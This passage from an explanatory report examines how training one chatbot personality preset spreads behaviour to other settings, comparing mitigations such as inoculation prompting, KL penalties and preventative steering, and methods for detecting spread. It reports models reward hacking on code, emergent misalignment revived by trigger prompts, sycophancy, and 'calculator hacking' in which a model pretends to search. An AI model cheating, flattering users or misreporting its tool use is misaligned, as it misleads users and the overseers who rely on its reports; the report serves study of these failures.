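The penalty applied only under the default prompt, but the model stopped hacking under the training prompt too. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made hacking rarer in every context, so the model seldom tried it and was seldom rewarded for it. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns the behaviour even if it would seldom try it on its own, because every example demonstrates it.

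This would be ideal for a tic like the goblins, but not for Quirky's playfulness, which the company wants to keep under Quirky's prompt. The programmer prompt is probably close to the default, and a more distinctive persona might survive the penalty better. Until someone tests that, teaching a wanted persona from examples looks safer than relying on a reward.

The guard also preserves any behaviour the model already had when the guard was added. ChatGPT was already mentioning goblins more often by GPT-5.1, so a guard added after that would have kept the default at the higher rate.

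### Gentler training and the choice of layers

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether ordinary tuning choices limit how far a trained behaviour spreads. They trained five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on other topics, such as cooking and home repairs. They also trained the models to be sycophantic about law or medicine.

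To compare the rates, they converted each one to its probit, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% about −1. Like log-odds, probits stretch out the ends of the scale. For a given pair of topics, the runs lay close to a straight line:

probit(rate on the other topic) ≈ α + β × probit(rate on the trained topic).

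Rates varied widely across models and training settings, but most fell near the same line. For medicine and home repairs, the line accounted for 97% of the variation.

If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6 (invented values), a model that gives unsafe advice in 84% of answers on the trained topic would do so in 54% of answers on the other topic. Gentler training that lowered the first rate to 50% would lower the second to 31%, but only because the model had learned less of the behaviour.

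The team tested LoRA, with widely varying numbers of added weights, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Both are common ways to restrain training. In Qwen2.5-14B, neither changed the slope β by more than 0.13 for any pair of topics. The earlier formula suggests that this is because both methods limit the total change in the weights without favouring a part specific to the training context over a shared one. If a and b(N) both shrink by half, the ratio k between the change elsewhere and the change under training stays the same. The slope β is a similar ratio, measured between topics.

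The line differs between models. After training on extreme sports, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of only 0.16 for medical advice, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model they had left out of the fit, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. A company would have to measure its own model before relying on such a prediction.

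The choice of which layers to train made more difference. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the team trained only three consecutive layers at a time, leaving the rest unchanged. Between medicine and home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. With results pooled over the five models, training the last three layers gave the lower slope for all ten pairs of topics.

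A lower slope helps mainly when the model has learned the behaviour well. The team compared runs with nearly the same rate of unsafe advice on the trained topic. Training the last layers lowered the rate on the other topic by a median of only 2 points across all 1,450 comparisons, but by a median of 28 points in the 376 comparisons where both runs gave unsafe advice at least half the time on the trained topic.

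Models trained to be sycophantic on one topic became about as sycophantic on others, whichever layers the training changed. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that sycophancy generalises so easily that models treat every topic like the trained one. This matters for a Friendly setting because agreeing with mistaken users was a side effect of warmth training. Nobody yet knows why later layers confine unsafe advice.

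All of these results concern spread between topics, but a personality menu needs to limit spread between settings. A persona should carry over fully from topic to topic, because someone who picks Quirky and moves from recipes to home repairs expects the same voice. Training that makes the persona fade on unfamiliar topics would weaken the setting for its own users. It also wouldn't necessarily protect the default, because users of the default can ask about the trained topic too. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether later-layer training limits spread between system prompts.

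### Asking for the behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting changes the prompts in the training data without modifying the loss or the layers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers and colleagues developed it at about the same time, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out during testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

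The method uses the gap described earlier between what a prompt already produces and the output being trained. If the prompt makes Spanish likely, the model can fit the examples with little change to its weights. The content of the prompt therefore matters. When the team trained models on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code prevented the wider misbehaviour that usually follows, but a similarly worded prompt without the mention of errors failed to prevent it.

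A persona's name can also work as an inoculation prompt if the model has been taught what the name stands for. The team first trained Qwen2.5-7B on the facts that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then inoculated against Spanish almost as well as the plain instruction, but "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

Wichers and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on four faults: cheating on code, a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, sycophancy about arithmetic, and toxic replies on Reddit. It reduced all four with little loss of the skill that the same data taught. They also found a way to choose a prompt before training, by measuring how strongly each candidate brings out the fault. In four of the five cases they checked, prompts that brought out the fault more strongly tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.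 In the fifth, the model had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and no candidate produced any cheating.

Small changes in wording can greatly weaken the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but much less so when "Respond" replaced "Behave". Prompts that asked for praise made the trained model praise users less, but most of them left its agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. A Friendly prompt that asks only for a warm manner might similarly limit the spread of that manner without limiting the spread of agreement with wrong answers.

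A preset's own prompt can inoculate against the traits it asks for, such as playfulness for Quirky, but not against a tic it doesn't mention, such as the goblins. To inoculate against that tic, the company would have to notice it, add a line asking for goblins to the prompt used in training, and leave that line out of the product's prompt.

Results under reinforcement learning are mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' coding test, inoculated models still cheated in 23% to 45% of their answers, depending on the prompt, with wide variation between runs. According to *Conditional misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the company's own reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun using it to train Claude. These figures don't contradict each other, because Zhao and colleagues counted the cheating itself,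 while MacDiarmid and colleagues counted the wider misbehaviour that follows from learning to cheat.

### How inoculated behaviour comes back

An inoculated behaviour remains in the model. Tan and colleagues could still bring it out with particular system prompts, and *Conditional misalignment* shows how many different prompts can do so.

In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, each with unusual formatting, together with about 3,000 ordinary examples. When they requested that formatting and asked the model its name, it claimed to be Hitler in 31% of replies. They then repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten models trained this way claimed to be Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt, but the models did so nearly every time when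 the inoculation prompt was restored.

This is a failure for safety, but a personality menu needs behaviour that appears under one prompt and nowhere else. However, related prompts also triggered the behaviour. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. Even a prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters could bring back the persona. A different inoculation prompt confined the persona much more cleanly, so the result depends heavily on wording.

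This kind of leak is a particular risk for personality presets because they resemble one another in wording and purpose. In another experiment, models trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" gave misaligned answers under harmless prompts about truthfulness. They did so especially often under one that began "You tell it like it is" and encouraged the model not to worry about causing offence. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor a version trained on secure code misbehaved under these prompts. A company could easily write a similar prompt for a blunt preset like Candid.

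The leak is smaller when a model trains on its own answers, as it does in reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, 11.6% of its replies under the exact inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model. Under two similar prompts there was no misalignment. But Qwen3-32B showed no benefit in a related test. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1%.

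If ordinary words cause leaks, a word with no other uses might avoid them. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model. To give the token a meaning, they trained the model on about 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave unsafely in a "quarantine mode", marked by the token, and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

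The model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same system prompt but without the documents or the new token. On broader tests, the misalignment rates were 17% and 41%. The system prompt alone gave no improvement over fine-tuning without one, so the improvement came from the token's learned meaning. However, a plain inoculation prompt led to a lower rate of risky advice, about the same broader misalignment, and better transfer of harmless features. The method also didn't work reliably on models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to those used in training increased misalignment even without the token, so the method hadn't fully confined the behaviour to prompts containing it.

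The team had rewritten the risky answers in German, capital letters, Shakespearean prose or verse, and these harmless styles carried over to ordinary use to varying degrees. The team intended this, since the documents had marked only unsafe behaviour as belonging to quarantine. A company with a personality menu would instead want good advice to carry over but the Shakespearean style to stay within its setting, so it would have to describe the style in the inoculation prompt, as Tan and colleagues did with Spanish.

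### Adding good examples

Large developers already mix training data from many sources, so they might expect ordinary examples to dilute an unwanted behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* tested this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, honest chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, and no more than about 2% of GPT-4.1's were.

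Then the researchers used a system prompt to tell the models to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The questions still had nothing to do with programming. With only 20% insecure code in the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. The format alone brought the misalignment back because it resembled the training data.

The subject of a question can have the same effect. In the fish recipe experiment mentioned earlier, GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

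Adding the good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 examples of good chat. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate on standard questions but far below the rates from mixing. Askin and colleagues also found that later training on good examples removed nearly all the misalignment from their models. The remaining misalignment would hardly matter if it were a harmless quirk, such as a stray mention of a goblin, but it is most worrying for rare, serious harms.

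*Conditional misalignment* explains these results by dividing what a model learns into a general tendency and tendencies tied to particular cues, much as the earlier formula divides a habit into a and b. Training on good examples reduces the general tendency, but it may not reduce a tendency tied to a code template if none of the examples contains such a template.

For a personality menu, the cue should be the preset's prompt. If a company trains the model on playful answers without that prompt, the model may learn to use the tic whenever a conversation looks playful, whatever the setting. Replay prevents some of this because its examples pair the default prompt with the original model's answers under that prompt. It will protect the default best if those examples include jokes, stories and fantasy games, which could otherwise become cues for the tic.

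### Steering the model while it trains

Inoculation can also act on a model's internal activity. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced this technique, called preventative steering. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait such as malice or sycophancy. Researchers can find it by averaging the activity over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that don't. Preventative steering adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector supplies the trait during training, the weights have less of it to learn.

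Mukherjee and colleagues computed such a vector from safe and unsafe medical answers, then added it to an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B as it generated text. The model began to give unsafe advice on other topics too, most often when they added the vector in the middle layers. A vector computed from one subject can therefore capture a trait that affects many, though this experiment induced the trait and didn't try to prevent it.

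Kaczér and colleagues later compared several defences against emergent misalignment, including a KL penalty and preventative steering with an "evil" vector. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the best defence was to mix in general examples that a well-behaved model would be likely to write but a misaligned one would be unlikely to. Because this is a form of data mixing, it may leave the same hidden cues. *Conditional misalignment* didn't check whether steering also leaves them, and notes that companies don't commonly use steering or KL penalties of this kind in production.

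Like inoculation prompting, preventative steering requires the company to know which trait it wants to keep out. A vector for playfulness might keep Quirky's manner out of the shared weights, but Quirky would tend to lack that manner too. The company could add the vector back whenever a user picks Quirky, but the persona would then depend on steering. In Lambert's tests, steered personas held up on some models but not others.

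### The methods compared

| Method | Main evidence | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty under the default prompt | Zhao and colleagues: goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B | Running a frozen copy of the model during training | With reinforcement learning, the behaviour also vanished under the training prompt |
| Replay of default answers | Zhao and colleagues: 4.0% in the same test | Generating and training on extra answers | Llama-3.1-8B still hacked 25.0% of tasks under other prompts |
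| LoRA or weight decay | Mukherjee and colleagues: slope changed by at most 0.13 | Little or none | Reduces spread mainly by weakening the behaviour itself |
| Training only the last layers | Mukherjee and colleagues: median 28 points less unsafe advice on other topics once well learned | Finding suitable layers for each model | No help with sycophancy, and no test between settings |
| Inoculation prompting | Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues: less of the unwanted trait in many tests | Identifying the trait and testing prompts | Related and even opposite prompts can revive the trait |
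| Learned token | O'Brien and colleagues: risky advice fell from 49% to 21% | About 300 million tokens of special documents | No better than a plain inoculation prompt, and similar prompts revive the fault |
| Mixing in or adding good examples | *Conditional misalignment*: almost no faults on standard questions | More training data | Faults return when a prompt resembles the bad examples |
| Preventative steering | Kaczér and colleagues: less effective than well-chosen data mixing | A vector for each trait, and access to the model's internal activity | Can't target a trait that nobody has identified |

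## How to test for spread between settings

None of these methods confines a behaviour reliably, so a company that trains one personality setting also has to check the others. A basic test is to send the model the same messages under every setting, before and after the training change, and compare how much each behaviour changed under each setting. Zhao and colleagues tested models under many prompts in this way, but they trained 120 copies because they were studying spread in general. A company checking a single change needs only the old and new versions of its model.

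### A grid of settings and behaviours

Suppose a company trains the Quirky setting with a new reward signal and then measures three behaviours. Each cell shows invented rates for before and after the training.

| Behaviour | Quirky (trained) | Friendly | Efficient | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a joke, per 100 answers | 20 → 40 | 5 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 |
| Contains "voilà", per 10,000 answers | 40 → 80 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
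| Agrees with a user's mistake, per 100 answers | 14 → 20 | 15 → 20 | 8 → 11 | 10 → 14 |

The change in jokes stayed within Quirky. The change in "voilà" spread to every setting, doubling the word's rate in each, but anyone who looked only at the rates after training would think the word was specific to Quirky. Narrowness, the gap in percentage points between Quirky and the average of the others, would also be misleading. It rises from about 0.39 to 0.77, which wrongly suggests that the word became more confined to Quirky.

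The last row shows a change in substance, because the model now agrees with more mistakes under every setting. This includes Efficient, whose users may see no change in tone to warn them.

A company can't test all 567 combinations of ChatGPT's presets and dials this way. It could test the seven presets with the dials left alone, then the default preset with each of the four dials turned up and turned down, for a total of 15 conditions. That would miss any problem that appears only when a user combines a preset with a dial.

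Most updates change several things at once, so to isolate the effect of the new Quirky reward, the company would need to train a second copy of the model without it. The company should also repeat the test on the finished update, because changes that each look beneficial can be harmful in combination, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

### How many answers a rare tic takes

For a behaviour that rises from rate p₁ to rate p₂, a standard approximation gives the number of answers needed from each version of the model, under each setting:

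n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, known as its power. For a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000, this comes to 7.84 × 0.0003 / 0.0001², or about 235,000 answers.

| Change in the example | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| "Voilà" under the default, 1 → 2 per 10,000 | 235,000 |
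| "Voilà" under Quirky, 40 → 80 per 10,000 | 5,800 |
| Agreement with mistakes under the default, 10 → 14 per 100 | 1,000 |

This difference can make a tic that has spread look confined to one setting. With 10,000 answers from each version under each setting, the team would very probably detect the doubling under Quirky. Under the default, it would expect about one "voilà" before training and two after, which is too few to establish a change. A team that treated "no significant change" as "no change" would wrongly report that the increase was limited to Quirky.

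Ordinary evaluation sets are even smaller. The study of warmth training by Ibrahim and colleagues used 1,625 questions, enough to detect a sizeable change in accuracy. But if 2 answers in 10,000 contained "voilà", the word would be missing from 72% of single runs through those questions. Asking each question 145 times would produce enough answers, but they would cover the same 1,625 subjects, and the tic might depend on the subject.

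To test for a rare tic, the team therefore needs answers from real traffic. The default setting produces plenty, but a preset that accounts for 2.5% of answers would reach 235,000 only after the whole product had produced 9.4 million.

By the time you can compare live traffic from before and after a release, users have already seen the new model, and they may also have changed what they ask. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models misbehaved from week to week. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. Changes to system prompts may account for some of this variation, but the variation is still a good reason to give both versions the same messages.

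### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has a method for doing this before release, called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next answer, and another model checks it for particular kinds of misbehaviour.

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible. OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, was correct in 7 of the 13.

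OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, for a behaviour that occurred in 35.2 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

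OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing two simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, and GPT-5.5 both answered messages from old GPT-5.5 conversations, so faults in the simulation should affect both similarly. The comparison predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The estimate for harassment was 8.6 per 100,000, about as rare as "voilà" in the example.

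Some of the reported changes may be false alarms. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without correcting for the number of tests. With 20 categories, about two would appear to have changed even if none had.

To turn this into a test of personality settings, a company could replay each message once per setting, with that setting's text in front. Long conversations can skew the results because they contain earlier answers from the old model. If one of those answers contains "voilà" and the new model also uses the word, it may just be copying. Using only the first message of each conversation avoids this problem but misses habits that take several turns to appear.

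Deployment simulation could have measured the goblin metaphors, but only if someone had chosen to count them. OpenAI says the method isn't suited to behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a tic that appears in 1 in 10,000 is 20 times as common as that. The study by Williams and colleagues included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, the releases in which the metaphors became more common, but it searched for misconduct, which doesn't cover whimsical metaphors. The only new kind of misalignment it found was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search.

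The ChatGPT simulations also leave out Codex, where employees noticed GPT-5.5's goblins. GPT-4o's flattery would have been easier to catch with simulations because it was common enough for users to notice quickly, but the company would still have needed a grader for sycophancy.

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. Predictions from these replays were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. A sample of 100,000 would be too small to detect "voilà" doubling from 1 per 10,000, but just large enough to detect a 175% rise from the same rate, which is how much "goblin" rose after GPT-5.1.

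### Finding a tic that nobody has named

OpenAI checked for "goblin" only because a researcher had happened to see the word a few times. A team that doesn't know which word to look for can count how many of the old and new answers contain each word under each setting, then look for the largest changes. If it counted total uses instead, one long story about a goblin could look like a trend. It also helps to count "goblin" and "goblins" together.

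Testing so many words produces false alarms. If the team tests 50,000 words at the 5% level, about 2,500 will seem to have changed by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of words, which leaves a threshold of one in a million for each word. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 per 10,000 then takes nearly 1 million answers from each version instead of 235,000. A less demanding option is to limit the false discovery rate, for example by accepting that about a tenth of the flagged words will be false alarms. This is reasonable because someone has to read examples of each flagged word anyway.

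Reading the answers is necessary because a word can become more common for good reasons. A word count could not have shown that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Given enough answers, it would probably have revealed the increase in mentions of goblins even if nobody had thought to look for it. It would be much less useful for detecting a rise in confidence or agreement, which affects many common words at once.

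*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes software that measures broader traits like these. It gives a language model two answers to the same prompt and asks which shows more of a trait, such as confidence or enthusiasm. The language model can also answer "both" or "neither". Comparing two answers is often easier than scoring each one for friendliness.

The result is a number called strength, which runs from −1 to 1:

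strength = κ × relevance.

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the language model picks one answer over the other. κ (Cohen's kappa) measures how consistently it picks the same side, from 0 if it picks both sides equally often to 1 if it always picks the same one. Suppose the model compares 500 pairs of answers from an old and a new version of Friendly, and finds a difference in enthusiasm in 300 of them. If it picks the new version in 240 of those and the old one in 60, relevance and κ are both 0.6, and strength, their product, is 0.36.

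An updated edition of *Feedback Forensics* (2025) gave 500 prompts to successive Claude, GPT and Gemini models and compared their answers with GPT-4o's. The GPT models' personality was less stable over time than that of the Claude or Gemini models. The same edition compared the public version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a version that had run on the ranking site Chatbot Arena. The Arena version was more verbose (a strength of 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95). Users had already noticed that the two versions seemed different, and these figures mean that the difference appeared in nearly every pair of answers.

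A company could run the same comparison on two versions of each preset. This might well have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, since complimenting the user is one of the traits the software measures. But it would have missed the goblins, because at 1 mention per 10,000 answers, 500 prompts would produce a mention only about 5% of the time, and the software would measure it only if creatures were on the list of traits. The software can also suggest traits by looking for differences between the answers, but only ones that appear in them. Even for common traits, the margin of error with 500 prompts can be as large as 0.09 either way.

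### Searching for the prompts that cause trouble

Some unwanted behaviours are rare overall but common for one kind of question. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these come from how developers assemble training data. Each dataset, or "chunk", teaches one behaviour, but the model also learns accidental patterns in it. For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The training data for a personality preset is also a chunk. If most of Quirky's examples are casual questions, the model may learn to be quirky whenever a question is casual.

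The search tool SURF starts from a written description of a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes about 360 prompts by combining features such as "is in Russian" or "asks for a yes or no". The model under test answers them, and a judge scores each answer for the fault. The next round uses more of the features that produced high scores. A search typically runs for up to 20 rounds.

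Murray and colleagues then examined 75 results for each model and fault. Of GPT-5.1's results, 63% showed the model focusing on a task and ignoring something else the user needed, such as help with distress, and 23% showed it wrongly contradicting the user. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because SURF searches for the worst prompts it can find. The faults also recurred when the team reworded the prompts and repeated them many times, usually in tens of percent of the model's answers.

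Adding Anthropic's published system prompts greatly reduced the failures in Claude models but didn't eliminate them. A company should therefore run the search with each preset's prompt, since a failure that one prompt suppresses may still appear under another.

SURF needs a description of the fault, so it wouldn't have found the goblins unless someone had described something similar, such as metaphors that don't suit the question. Its judge also checks for answers that users would find unwarranted, and a single charming mention of a goblin might not count. SURF is better suited to checking whether a blunt preset has made the default setting contradict users who are right.

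### Tracing a behaviour to its source

Once a team knows a behaviour has spread, it has to find the cause. Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, which traces a faulty answer to the training data. A language model first lists ten features of each prompt and each answer in that data. Given a faulty answer, TURF finds training answers with similar features and counts the features their prompts share.

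The team tested TURF on Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code when a question used formal language, and TURF traced this to coding datasets with unusually formal prompts. For example, the word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses came from one coding dataset.

Tülu 3 also has a verbal tic much like the goblins. It tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". In the training data, the answers to 93% of such problems included that phrase, in more than 100,000 examples. When Murray and colleagues removed the phrase from the data and retrained the model, the tic disappeared.

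TURF works only on examples used for supervised fine-tuning, so it couldn't have identified the reward for the Nerdy personality as a cause of the goblin mentions. It could have found those mentions in GPT-5.5's training data, but a simple word search was enough for that.

A reward audit on matched answers, like OpenAI's, can do that. A company could run one before training instead of afterwards. It would take ordinary answers, copy each with one thing added, such as a goblin, a joke or agreement with a mistake, and score both versions. Adding the word deliberately matters because a rare word may hardly ever appear in the model's own answers. Scoring takes less compute than training, so the company could try hundreds of vivid nouns, which might well have included "goblin".

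Findeis and colleagues provide a similar check for preference data. In a dataset rated by several kinds of judges, the preference for longer answers had a strength of 0.30 to 0.37 among people and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. A company that uses a model to score its presets may therefore get scores that slightly exaggerate human taste.

An audit of this kind can't replace the grid, because it shows which behaviour a reward favours but not whether that behaviour will spread to other settings. The audit should also use the combined reward that the model will receive. In the GPT-4o update, the signal from users' ratings caused harm partly by weakening the main reward signal, which an audit of either signal alone could have missed.

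Finally, the grid needs some prompts that resemble the training context, because a fault that disappears on standard questions can return on these. After training Quirky, a company could test the default with playful messages and with custom instructions that ask for a similar style. Murray and colleagues tested Tülu 3 this way by rewriting 1,500 logic questions in the format of one of its training datasets without changing their meaning. Its answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, another developer's model, changed very little, so the new format hadn't simply made the questions harder.

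A test like this could reveal a tic that appears under the default setting only when a user makes a joke. OpenAI didn't need it to find the goblins, which were already appearing in ordinary conversations, but it would help check whether a later fix had removed the habit or only limited it to replies to playful messages.

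## Product design and what users are told

If tests show that a habit has spread, a company can retrain the shared model. It can also separate the setting so that training for it no longer changes the weights the other settings use.

### Five places to put a setting

| Where the setting lives | Can training for it change other settings? | How well the persona holds | Cost of serving it | Evidence from products |
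|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | There is no training | Weakly | Extra text to read before each answer | Grok's personas |
| System prompt, plus training of the shared weights | Yes | More firmly | Same as a prompt | ChatGPT's Nerdy |
| Adapter for each setting | Only through reused answers | Probably firmly | A little memory per setting | No public case |
| Steering vector for each setting | Only through reused answers | Varies by model | Almost nothing | No public case |
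| Separate model for each setting | Only through reused answers | Firmly | A whole extra model | GPT-4o, kept partly for its tone |

If a company rewrites Quirky's prompt, nothing changes for people who use Efficient, and the company can undo the edit within minutes. But a prompted persona is shallow, as Lambert and colleagues found when they told models to break character.

Training the shared weights gives a firmer persona without making each answer more expensive, but it is the only one of the five methods that directly changes the model for people who never choose the setting. In its account of the goblins, OpenAI suspected its "personality instruction-following training", a phrase that could cover many styles at once. Training on many styles might help. If a company rewards the model for following hundreds of different style prompts, including plain and terse ones, a tic that suits one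 style will lower the model's score under others. Nobody seems to have tested this on a personality menu.

An adapter is a small set of added weights, like the LoRA weights in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, except that the server switches it on only for its own setting. For a setting s, the model uses

W(s) = W + B(s)A(s),

where W is a frozen matrix of shared weights, and B(s) and A(s) are two thin matrices that belong to that setting. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, a common size, adds 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8%. Training Quirky changes only Quirky's two matrices, so the default keeps exactly the weights it had.

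Adapters make serving more complicated, because a server that handles many users at once has to apply the right adapter to each answer. Each adapter is also fitted to the weights it was trained with, so a menu of seven options could need seven new adapters whenever the shared model changes. ChatGPT's dials would probably have to stay in the prompt, because they allow too many combinations to train an adapter for each.

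A steering vector is even smaller, with 4,096 numbers for a layer of that width. The company has to recompute it for each new model, and the tests by Lambert and colleagues suggest that it won't maintain the persona on all of them. The vector can also change more than tone, as the one for unsafe medical advice did.

Adapters and vectors don't stop personality traits from spreading through training data, since the next shared model could still pick up Quirky's tics if it is trained on Quirky's answers. They also don't separate tone from substance, since a model with a warm adapter could agree with mistaken users as readily as the warm models did.

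A company can isolate a personality by giving it a separate model, but it must then run and maintain a second system. The separate model keeps its style when the company's other models change, but it also misses their improvements. The closest public example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 and then restored. OpenAI (2026) explained in its retirement notice that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February.

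### A fixed prompt on a changing model

Even when a setting exists only as a prompt, its effect will change when the company updates the underlying model, because different weights process the same text.

*Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared how models respond to identical instructions. A system prompt gave the model two traits from a list of 144 and told it to adopt one without naming its choice. A second model then judged which trait the answer showed. After 10,256 trials per model, the researchers ranked the traits by how often the judge picked them.

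Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, and "enthusiastic" fell by 47 places. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th. The test shows which of two traits a model favors, so GPT-5.1 might still write poetically when that is the only trait requested. But presets often specify several traits at once. Nerdy's prompt described a mentor who was both playful and wise, and a new model could put more weight on the wisdom.

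The team also ranked the traits by how strongly each of nine models from different developers favoured them. The rankings were most similar for the top traits, such as "structured", and differed most for those in the middle, including "playful" and "poetic". A personality menu depends heavily on these middle-ranked traits, so a preset's prompt may need rewriting for each new model.

ChatGPT's everyday models, which OpenAI calls Instant, changed style often in 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and its separate notes for ChatGPT record five such changes in less than four months:

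| Date | Model | Change in style |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Fewer gratuitous emojis |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | Better-paced answers with fewer bullet points |

None of the five notices mentions the presets. The menu changed only once in that time, when OpenAI removed Nerdy. Someone who used Quirky throughout could have seen fewer emojis in May without changing the emoji setting. A change can even come mid-conversation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, it automatically moved existing chats to newer models.

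OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* warns that tone or style may differ after an update and recommends the personality features to users who want to shape the answers. However, those features run on the same models whose changes they are meant to soften.

### What other companies offer and disclose

The public knows most about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, partly because its website accidentally revealed prompts for its personas. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that these included prompts for a therapist and a doctor. Another prompt instructed Grok to convince users that conspiracy theories were true, so choosing that persona was meant to change the substance of the answers.

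Grok has also let users write their own styles. TestingCatalog's *xAI is working on personality feature for Grok* describes an early version, seen in February 2025, with ready-made styles that people could copy and edit. A copy of Grok 3's system prompt, reposted on the developer site Volcengine, has a placeholder for the user's preferred style and an instruction to apply it to every response. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, by contrast, requested code and emails are supposed to follow the task rather than the user's chosen style.

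xAI has used prompts for repairs too. Willison (2025) shows how the company dealt with Grok 4 picking up false ideas about its identity from the web. It added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to trust outside sources on that subject, and later extended the line. This shows that prompts do a lot of the work in Grok, but xAI may also train the model for its personas.

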